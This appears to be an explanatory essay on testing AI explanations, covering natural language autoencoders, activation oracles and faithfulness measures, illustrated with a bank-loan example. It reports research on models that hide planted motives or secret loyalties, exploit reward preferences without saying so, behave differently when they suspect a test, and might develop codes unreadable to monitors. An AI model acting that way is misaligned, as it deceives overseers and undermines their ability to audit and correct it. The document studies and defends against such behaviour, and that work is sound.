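The questions about system prompts and film reviews had known answers, but nobody knows everything an activation represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026, describes a method that doesn't need known answers. It trains two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description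 must have carried information about it.

Both begin as copies of the model under study, whose own weights stay fixed. For an activation h, one round works like this:

1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with h (rescaled) in place of one of the tokens.
2. It writes an explanation z, which consists of a few short passages and runs to at most about 500 tokens.
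3. The reconstructor, which contains only the layers up to the one that h came from, processes z and outputs an estimate ĥ.
4. The training program computes the squared error, |h − ĥ|².

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (total variance)

The total variance is the error the reconstructor would make if it always output the average activation, regardless of the text. Suppose that is 0.5, and the NLA's average error is 0.15. The error is then 30 percent of the total variance, so the NLA explains the other 70 percent. The NLAs in the paper explain 60 to 80 percent, so their text leaves out 20 to 40 percent of the variance.

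Plain copies can't do this, because the verbaliser has never received a late-layer activation as an input token and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce this summary from the snippet's final activation, and the reconstructor to recover the activation from the summary. This usually brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Opus had access only to the text, so its summaries are educated guesses, and the researchers accept that these introduce unknown biases.

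The rest of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reward for each is the negative of its squared error. Suppose four explanations leave errors of 0.10, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20. The average is 0.15, so the update makes the verbaliser more likely to write text like the first two and less like the last two. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations to reduce its own error. A penalty also limits how far the verbaliser drifts from the style of the warm start.

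### What a low error guarantees

The squared error only compares two lists of numbers, so it doesn't require the text between them to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, the text in some runs became garbled even as the variance explained went up. The explanations stay readable because training started from readable ones and didn't change them enough to make them unreadable, though the writing still gets worse as training goes on.

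A low error doesn't require the text to be true either. Suppose the verbaliser describes the activation before the delete command as "an abandoned folder from 2019 called tmp_backup", but the company has no such folder. If the reconstructor has learned that descriptions like this go with old files whose names begin with tmp, it will still rebuild most of the right activation, and the verbaliser will receive a high reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. A low error is good evidence that the text as a whole carries information, but it doesn't show that any particular claim in the text is correct. For this reason, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges faithfulness one claim at a time.

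NLAs can still be useful despite this objection, because much evidence is informative without being literally true. The question is then how much of an explanation other experiments support.

### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went back to the couplet about the carrot, where an earlier Claude model had planned its rhyme in advance. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same first line and read the NLA's text for the activation at the end of it, which mentioned rabbits again and again. They then edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese. With R for the reconstructor, they calculated the difference the edit made and added it to the real activation:

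Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

h ← h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. One version of the line described the hunger as "like a ferocious mouse".

This worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were incoherent, and one ended with a bracketed note about its humorous intent. The researchers suggest that the plan may have mattered most at a different layer or been spread over several tokens. Even so, an edit made in plain English changed Claude's behaviour in the direction its wording implied, which would be hard to explain if the text had no connection with the plan.

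A good deal of the same explanation was made up, including a quoted request to fix a poem and the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", neither of which was in the input. So an explanation can be accurate enough about the rabbit to steer the next line and still be wrong about what Claude had just read.

Another experiment addresses the objection that the edit just made Claude more likely to write any word about mice. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's text to describe a penalty on even numbers instead of a reward, leaving Claude to choose the number. Adding the resulting difference made Claude choose odd numbers more often, and it had a larger effect than adding a random direction. However, Claude's original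 tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Tests, hidden motives and a reply in Russian

A safety test loses much of its value if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA explanations contained signs of test awareness on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The figure was 16 percent in a test of whether Claude would do damage while coding, such as by deleting important files, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

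To get these figures, the researchers picked 50 tokens at random from each of Claude's responses. They counted the response as aware if an automated grader found awareness in even one of the 50 explanations. This rule makes false alarms add up. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, the share of responses counted as aware would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The figure for ordinary conversations is well below that, so such inventions must be rare there. A harder problem is that SWE-bench tasks have a recognisable format, so an explanation that mentions SWE-bench might reflect what the text looks like and not any suspicion on Claude's part. To separate the two, the researchers added a direction for "being tested" to Claude's activations, which increased the signs of awareness, and then subtracted it, which decreased them. Rewriting the tasks to look more natural also tended to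 reduce the signs. These results make it likely that the measure tracks something real, but the researchers warn that its absolute level means little. The claim that SWE-bench produces far more signs of suspicion than ordinary use is therefore safer than the claim that Claude suspects a test a quarter of the time.

Another experiment used a model with a planted trait, so the researchers knew the right answer. They had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that the systems that score AI answers share 52 odd preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent, itself a Claude model, then had to work out the motive behind the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs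 with an NLA, and in less than 3 percent without one, even with other tools for looking inside the model.

That is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85 percent of the time, and NLAs didn't help it find significantly more of the odd behaviours themselves. The results also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later one mentioned specific preferences but not the motive that connected them.

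The verbaliser in this experiment began as a copy of the planted-trait model, so it had already learned from the documents about the Oxford study. When an explanation named the study, the verbaliser could have been reading it from the activation or recalling it from its own training. An auditor who wants to know whether the model has learned about the study can accept either source, since both come from the same training. But the company's engineers want to know what was in one activation just before one command, so they would need to tell the two sources apart.

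NLAs have also helped explain a problem that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English questions in Russian or another foreign language. In one Russian case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the first likely clue, the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, then searched for such data and found it. This is the most convincing kind of success, because the NLA only suggested where to look and the researchers confirmed their guess independently in the training data.

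### Names that nobody mentioned

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations' claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat through training while the variance explained rose. The false claims usually fit the passage's theme. For example, an explanation for a passage on Korean royal records named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Broad claims were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once.

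In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the source text did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims. The explanations were still informative enough for a separate language model that saw only the explanations to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

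One example suggests how both can be true. A text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but together they indicate that the passage is about somebody's real name and that the name has a double l near the end, which might well help a reconstructor.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different models and judges. The percentages from Lek and colleagues may also overstate the problem. Their judge compared each claim with the text before the activation, so it would mark a correct statement about the model's plans as unsupported if the text didn't mention those plans. Even so, a reader can't tell a correct statement about a plan from an invented one by looking at the explanation.

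Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four directions of length 1 (right, left, up or down), and the explanation is just "horizontal", which is true. If the reconstructor guesses "right", the squared error is 0 when the answer is "right" and 4 when it is "left", for an average of 2. Without an explanation, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The explanation therefore earns no reward, even though it rules out half the possibilities. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy falls between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose "right", so the explanation earns a reward. In three models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information and limited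 the growth in unsupported claims. The underlying problem remains because explanations are still rewarded for helping to predict the activation, not for being true.

### Private codes and single claims

Two models that train only with each other could develop a code in which, for example, "The tone is formal" stands for a legal document, without a human reader knowing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. If the models relied on hidden signals in the wording, the reconstructor should have done much worse with the new versions. It did only slightly worse, and the gap didn't widen during training. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had an uninvolved model reword explanations from one released NLA and also found little sign of a code. The reconstructor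 therefore seems to rely on the general meaning of the words, whether or not the explanation is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one did, so if a deletion does a lot of damage, the claim may have been true. But the pattern was too noisy to rely on in any one explanation.

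Denamganaï measured the weakness by comparing explanations with rivals. When the rival described an activation from a different conversation, the reconstructor favoured the right explanation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same explanation with one claim made false, it favoured the original only 60.2 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. With 35 such pairs, the standard error is 6.7 points, so the result is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. The test also treated the NLA's own explanation as true, although it may already have contained errors. Still, the gap between the two results is large, and it follows from how NLAs are trained. The reconstructor learns to produce one activation from one text, and is not trained to distinguish a true description from a nearly true one. For the engineers, "the model is deleting an old temporary file"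 and "the model is deleting an old legal file" could be such a pair.

### The oracle that lost its own word

So far the explainers have made things up or missed things in no particular pattern. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026), Bersia and Gaintseva found one that systematically missed what an auditor would most want to know. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave helpful hints without saying the word, and others refused to discuss it. They then trained an activation oracle on the activations of each copy, using the same questions and method every time, so the oracles differed only in which model had supplied the activations.

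Surprisingly, the oracle with long experience of the "leaf" model was the worst at reading it. The table gives the results for the models that offered hints and whose secret-keeping training included no ordinary conversation.

| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Oracle named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
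| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

The 94 percent is far above the 21 percent that Karvonen and colleagues reported for Taboo, but the tasks weren't equally hard. Ninety percent of the training data for their secret-keeping models was ordinary chat, which should make a secret harder to find.

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the word hidden by the model it was trained on. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. The oracle still represented the word it failed to report, since a probe on one of its late layers could identify the secret word far more often than the one time in five expected from guessing. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's special training from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right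 word recovered more than when they did the same to any other group of layers.

The oracle can fail this way without being trained to conceal anything. One possible explanation is that the secret word left a trace in nearly every activation the oracle trained on, whatever the question was. A signal that is always present doesn't help distinguish between answers, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva located the failure but didn't establish its cause.

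Repeated sampling might not expose this failure. The oracles often remained confident while giving the wrong word, so twenty samples could agree on it.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by training their oracles only on the original model. An auditor can do the same if she has a version from before the model learned to conceal anything, but a company that buys a finished model may not have one. Training on a concealing model doesn't always hide the secret, however. The NLA in Anthropic's audit started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, and it still helped the auditor find the motive in some runs.

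The July study is also small, covering only five words and one base model. The researchers chose artificial secrets, unlike a goal that a model might pick up in ordinary training. The differences between oracles were smaller for the models that refused to discuss their word, because those models were harder for every oracle to read. Nobody has yet tested whether the same blind spot would appear in larger models or in NLAs.

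## How can an explanation be tested without understanding its source?

Suppose a bank's language model turns down an application for a £10,000 loan and explains that the applicant's income of £24,000 is too low. Nobody at the bank can find the reason in the model's weights, and tools that put activations into words sometimes produce false details. But the bank can still check whether income was the reason. It can see whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions. It can change the income and run the model again. It can also try the same method of explanation on models whose reasons it already knows, and compare methods that tend to fail in different ways.

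### Predicting other decisions

Suppose an employee reads the refused application, predicts the model's decisions on a hundred similar ones, and gets 70 right. A colleague who has also read the explanation gets 85 right, so the explanation probably contains information about how the model treats applications like these. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an explanation helps people predict a model's decisions.

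In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets, including medical records, census data and moral dilemmas for a driverless car. For example, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. The researchers then asked it about a second patient from the same records who differed in at most two respects, such as age and cholesterol. Five language models tried to predict this second answer, with and without the explanation. Each dataset supplied 1,000 such pairs of questions.

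The researchers calculated two scores:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without)

Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5 to 81.8 percent. This gain of 9.3 points was about 34 percent of the 27.5 points possible, a share called the normalised gain. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11.0 to 36.5 percent, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors.

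Larger models didn't always explain themselves better. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose with each increase in size, from 11.0 percent for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 35.6 percent for the one with 32 billion. But the best Gemma 3 model was the second smallest, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable in its family, scored 28.4 percent, below Sonnet. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, and that size stops mattering much above a modest level of ability.

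Some results were much worse than these averages. The normalised gain was 42.8 percent on diabetes records but 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations made predictions clearly worse. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

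Some of the gain may also have little to do with the model's real reasons. Without an explanation, the predictors too often expected the second answer to differ from the first, and almost any sensible explanation might have corrected this. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gains were still between 28.0 and 33.2 percent, compared with 30.2 to 35.9 percent for the models' own explanations, which did better in all five families. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but explanations from other models provided most of the benefit.

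### A good prediction from the wrong cause

An explanation can predict well because the factor it names usually accompanies the real cause. Suppose the bank's model ignores income and refuses everyone from certain postcodes. Of a hundred applicants, 50 live in those postcodes, and 45 of them have low incomes. Only 5 of the other 50 have low incomes. An employee who believes the explanation about income will predict 90 of the 100 decisions correctly. She will be wrong about the five applicants with higher incomes in the refused postcodes and the five with low incomes elsewhere, so the bank learns most by testing the explanation on people like them.

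Even perfect predictions wouldn't show how the model reached its decisions. Suppose every loan is for £10,000 and costs £2,500 a year to repay. A model that refuses anyone with an income below £25,000 will refuse the same people as a model that refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 10 percent of income. The difference between the models may not matter to an applicant, but it will matter to the bank once it offers £20,000 loans. Claude's explanation that it carries the one has the same weakness, since it predicts every correct sum.

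### Changing the factor named

To test whether income mattered, the bank can raise it to £40,000, leave the rest of the application unchanged and run the model again. If the model refused the original application in 28 of 30 runs and refuses the new one in 3 of 30, income almost certainly mattered. If the bank changes only the postcode and the refusals continue, it can also reject the rival explanation that postcode led to this applicant's refusal.

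In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. Their system, CHIVE, looks through a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and has an AI agent edit the prompt to find the cause. When Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min), it gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. The agent then renamed the two inputs a and b, which didn't change what the code did, and the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. This showed, without anyone looking inside the model, that the original names had led to the mistake.

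An edit can still give the wrong impression. If the applicant also has large debts, and either problem would be enough for a refusal, raising her income alone will change nothing. The bank might conclude that income played no part, even though raising it after removing the debts would change the decision. An edit can also introduce a new reason for refusal. If it gives a part-time cleaner an income of £90,000, the model might refuse her because the application looks fraudulent. When an edit to income changes the decision, it shows that income mattered, but not what else did or how the model used it.

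### Marking explanations against a known answer

The bank could also train copies of its model to refuse people for reasons the bank has chosen. One copy would refuse applicants with low incomes, another those from certain postcodes, and another those under 25. If an explanation method gives income as the reason every time, the bank will know that the method can't tell these causes apart. If the method identifies the right cause each time, the bank has good evidence that the method can detect reasons planted in this way.

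Reasons planted in other ways may be much harder to detect. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An investigating agent could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using ordinary conversation and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which had a second model write many pieces of text for the model under investigation to continue. This tool raised the success rate to more than 80 percent when the behaviour had been planted with documents describing it. It helped much less with behaviours planted through example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the tougher of two kinds of training against admitting the behaviour. The researchers also found that a tool could produce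 good evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes ignored the evidence or couldn't separate it from noise.

Success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change another model's behaviour. Giving it activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped investigators with planted traits. The researchers explain that a planted secret stands out because a word like "moon" is active in a conversation that never mentions the moon. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, and the investigator needs to know which part led to the behaviour. The NLA's text explicitly linked part of the prompt to the behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

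The tools may still be useful for natural behaviours despite this result. The predictor could only read activations, not change them, and nobody knows how many of the edits it could have predicted even with a perfect explanation. But the bank shouldn't assume that a method will explain ordinary refusals just because it worked on the trained copies.

### Do the measures measure anything?

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that the usual tests of faithfulness, which change the input and watch the output, aren't suitable for language models. Part of their case is that a model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the bank's model refuses an application 60 percent of the time. If the bank runs it once before an edit and once after, and the edit has no effect at all, the decision will still change with a probability of

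2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

The bank would find a "cause" almost half the time by luck.

Repeating the runs largely solves this problem. With 30 runs before an edit and 30 after, chance typically moves the refusal rate by about 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if it moved the rate by 15 or less. Mayne and colleagues instead calculated the normalised gain for a predictor that always knew a model's most likely answer. It would have been 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, while the real predictors reached about 35 percent for each. Variation in the models' answers therefore accounts for some of the shortfall, but much less than half.

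Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can alter a model's answer. If raising the applicant's income changes the decision, the bank should check that writing "24,000 pounds" instead of "£24,000" doesn't. They further object that many tests treat the parts of an input as if each contributed separately, which fails for the applicant with both a low income and large debts. Changing two things at once, as Mayne and colleagues often did, helps with this. They took their second questions from real records, which reduces the risk that a model reacts to something artificial about an edit. Karvonen and colleagues left out behaviours that shifted with minor rewording, so their results apply mainly to behaviours with a fairly simple cause.

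The measures also disagree with one another, which is harder to explain. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two of them on a set of questions and found that, averaged over four models, they disagreed on 48 percent of the explanations, close to the 50 percent expected from two coin flips.

As the hint test showed, a single test can give different results depending on who marks it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, found that the marking method can also reverse the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve under one method and seventh under another. Although both methods were supposed to measure faithfulness, they mostly measured different things. The more generous method often accepted any mention of the hint, while the stricter one was meant to require that the model had treated the hint as a reason for its answer.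 For hints that gave someone's opinion, 883 chains of thought passed only the generous method and 2 passed only the strict one.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) defend chains of thought in a similar way in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests. Giving the models more computation at answer time raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90 percent in some settings. On this view, "your income is too low" can be a faithful explanation even if it leaves out the applicant's debts. That is reasonable, but an applicant who earns more and is refused again because of her debts will still feel misled, so the bank needs to decide whether it is testing explanations for faithfulness or completeness.

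This defence doesn't help a measure that can't identify a true explanation. The same two researchers tested seven measures on models whose reasons were known (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*). They made one version of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. For the first version, a good measure should score "because Berlin is" above "because London is". All seven measures often did no better than chance. In the main experiments, the researchers supplied the false facts in the prompt, so a model may sometimes have answered without using them, and a measure would then have been marked against the wrong answer. Still, anyone who uses a faithfulness score should first check whether it passes a test like this.

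### When two checks count as two

Since every test has weaknesses, the bank might use several and see whether they agree. This helps less if the tests make the same mistakes.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 explanations and half of them are true. A check is right 90 percent of the time, so it passes 450 of the 500 true explanations and 50 of the 500 false ones. Of the 500 explanations that pass, 450 are true, so an explanation that passes has a 90 percent chance of being true.

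Now the bank applies a second check, also right 90 percent of the time, to the 500 that passed. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it confirms 405 of the 450 true explanations and only 5 of the 50 false ones. The probability that an explanation is true after both confirmations is

405 / (405 + 5) ≈ 98.8 percent

If the second check makes exactly the same errors as the first, it confirms all 500 again, and the probability stays at 90 percent. In an intermediate case, where the second check repeats the first verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, two confirmations raise the probability to about 94 percent.

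An independent second check would reject 45 of the true explanations that passed the first and 45 of the false ones, so if the two checks disagree, the explanation is again as likely to be true as false.

Two checks from different companies may not be independent. If the bank asks two language models why the application failed, both may blame income because both were trained on thousands of articles about people who were refused loans for that reason. Asking one activation oracle the same question twenty times provides even less independent evidence. A better way to check a written explanation is to change the income and rerun the model being explained, since the result doesn't depend on which reasons usually sound good. A probe can fail in a different way from either method.

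The models with planted reasons can show how often two methods make the same mistakes. If each method is wrong on 10 of 100 such models and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about one. If both are wrong on eight or nine, the second method adds very little. The 90 percent accuracy figure also has to be measured, and for most methods nobody has done that on cases like the bank's.

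### Claims about inner states

Suppose a method of explanation has been right about income, debts and postcodes hundreds of times, and then reports that the model suspected the application was a test. The bank can't settle whether this is true with a simple edit. It could make the application look more realistic, but if the decision changed, the cause might be the new details rather than the model's suspicion.

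Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test has this limit. Anyone who can edit a prompt and run the model doesn't need a tool to predict the result, and tools matter most where no such experiment is possible. They argue that if a tool fails on questions people can check, there is little reason to trust it on harder ones. That seems right, but success on the checkable questions is weaker evidence that the tool will be right on the harder ones. Like the human simulator in the vault example, an explainer could pass every check on income and still be wrong about the suspicion.

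The gap is smaller for some inner states than for others. Many of the edits in CHIVE depend on how a model interpreted something, such as an ambiguous sentence, which is already a modest claim about what happens inside it. To test a claim of suspicion, the bank could shift the model's activations along a direction for "being tested", as Anthropic's researchers did, and see whether the decision changes. This would add to the evidence, although the bank would have to trust that the direction really represents "being tested".

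### Training to pass the test

If the bank uses a test to train its explainer, a high score on that test becomes less informative. If income decided 90 percent of the refusals in the training data, an explainer that always gives income as the reason would score 90 percent without using any information about the individual case. A balanced set of examples would expose this shortcut, but there are subtler ones.

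Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for mentioning insertions in the prompt that had changed their answers. They checked for two ways a model could game this reward: writing less to avoid mentioning the wrong thing, or copying large parts of the prompt to mention everything. They report finding neither. But such a check covers only tricks that someone has thought of, and the models' weak results on a different kind of influence suggest that much of what they learned was specific to the training test.

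In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to produce reasoning that scored well on one measure of faithfulness, then applied other measures. Among the four measures that alter the written reasoning, training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. That is only moderately better than the half expected if the other scores had moved at random.

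A measure that works on the model's weights did better. It removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. Training on it also improved scores on the other kind of measure in 24 of 30 comparisons on the first dataset and 23 of 25 on the second. Whether training produces a general improvement therefore depends heavily on the choice of test.

Karvonen and colleagues found similarly mixed results. They cite a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions. They trained their own models to predict how thousands of varied edits would affect the models' behaviour, and these models also improved on hints and on a new source of prompts. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the effects equally well, so the models had probably learned facts about their behaviour that any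 observer could learn. When the researchers trained models to write full explanations instead, the results on new cases were worse. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong, which misled strong predictors.

The bank can protect itself by keeping some tests out of training. For instance, it could train its explainer on edits to income and debts, then grade it on edits to postcodes and on models with planted reasons. It would also need new tests from time to time. If it tries fifty versions of the explainer and keeps the one that scores best on the held-back tests, it is selecting for success on those tests even though no version trained on them.
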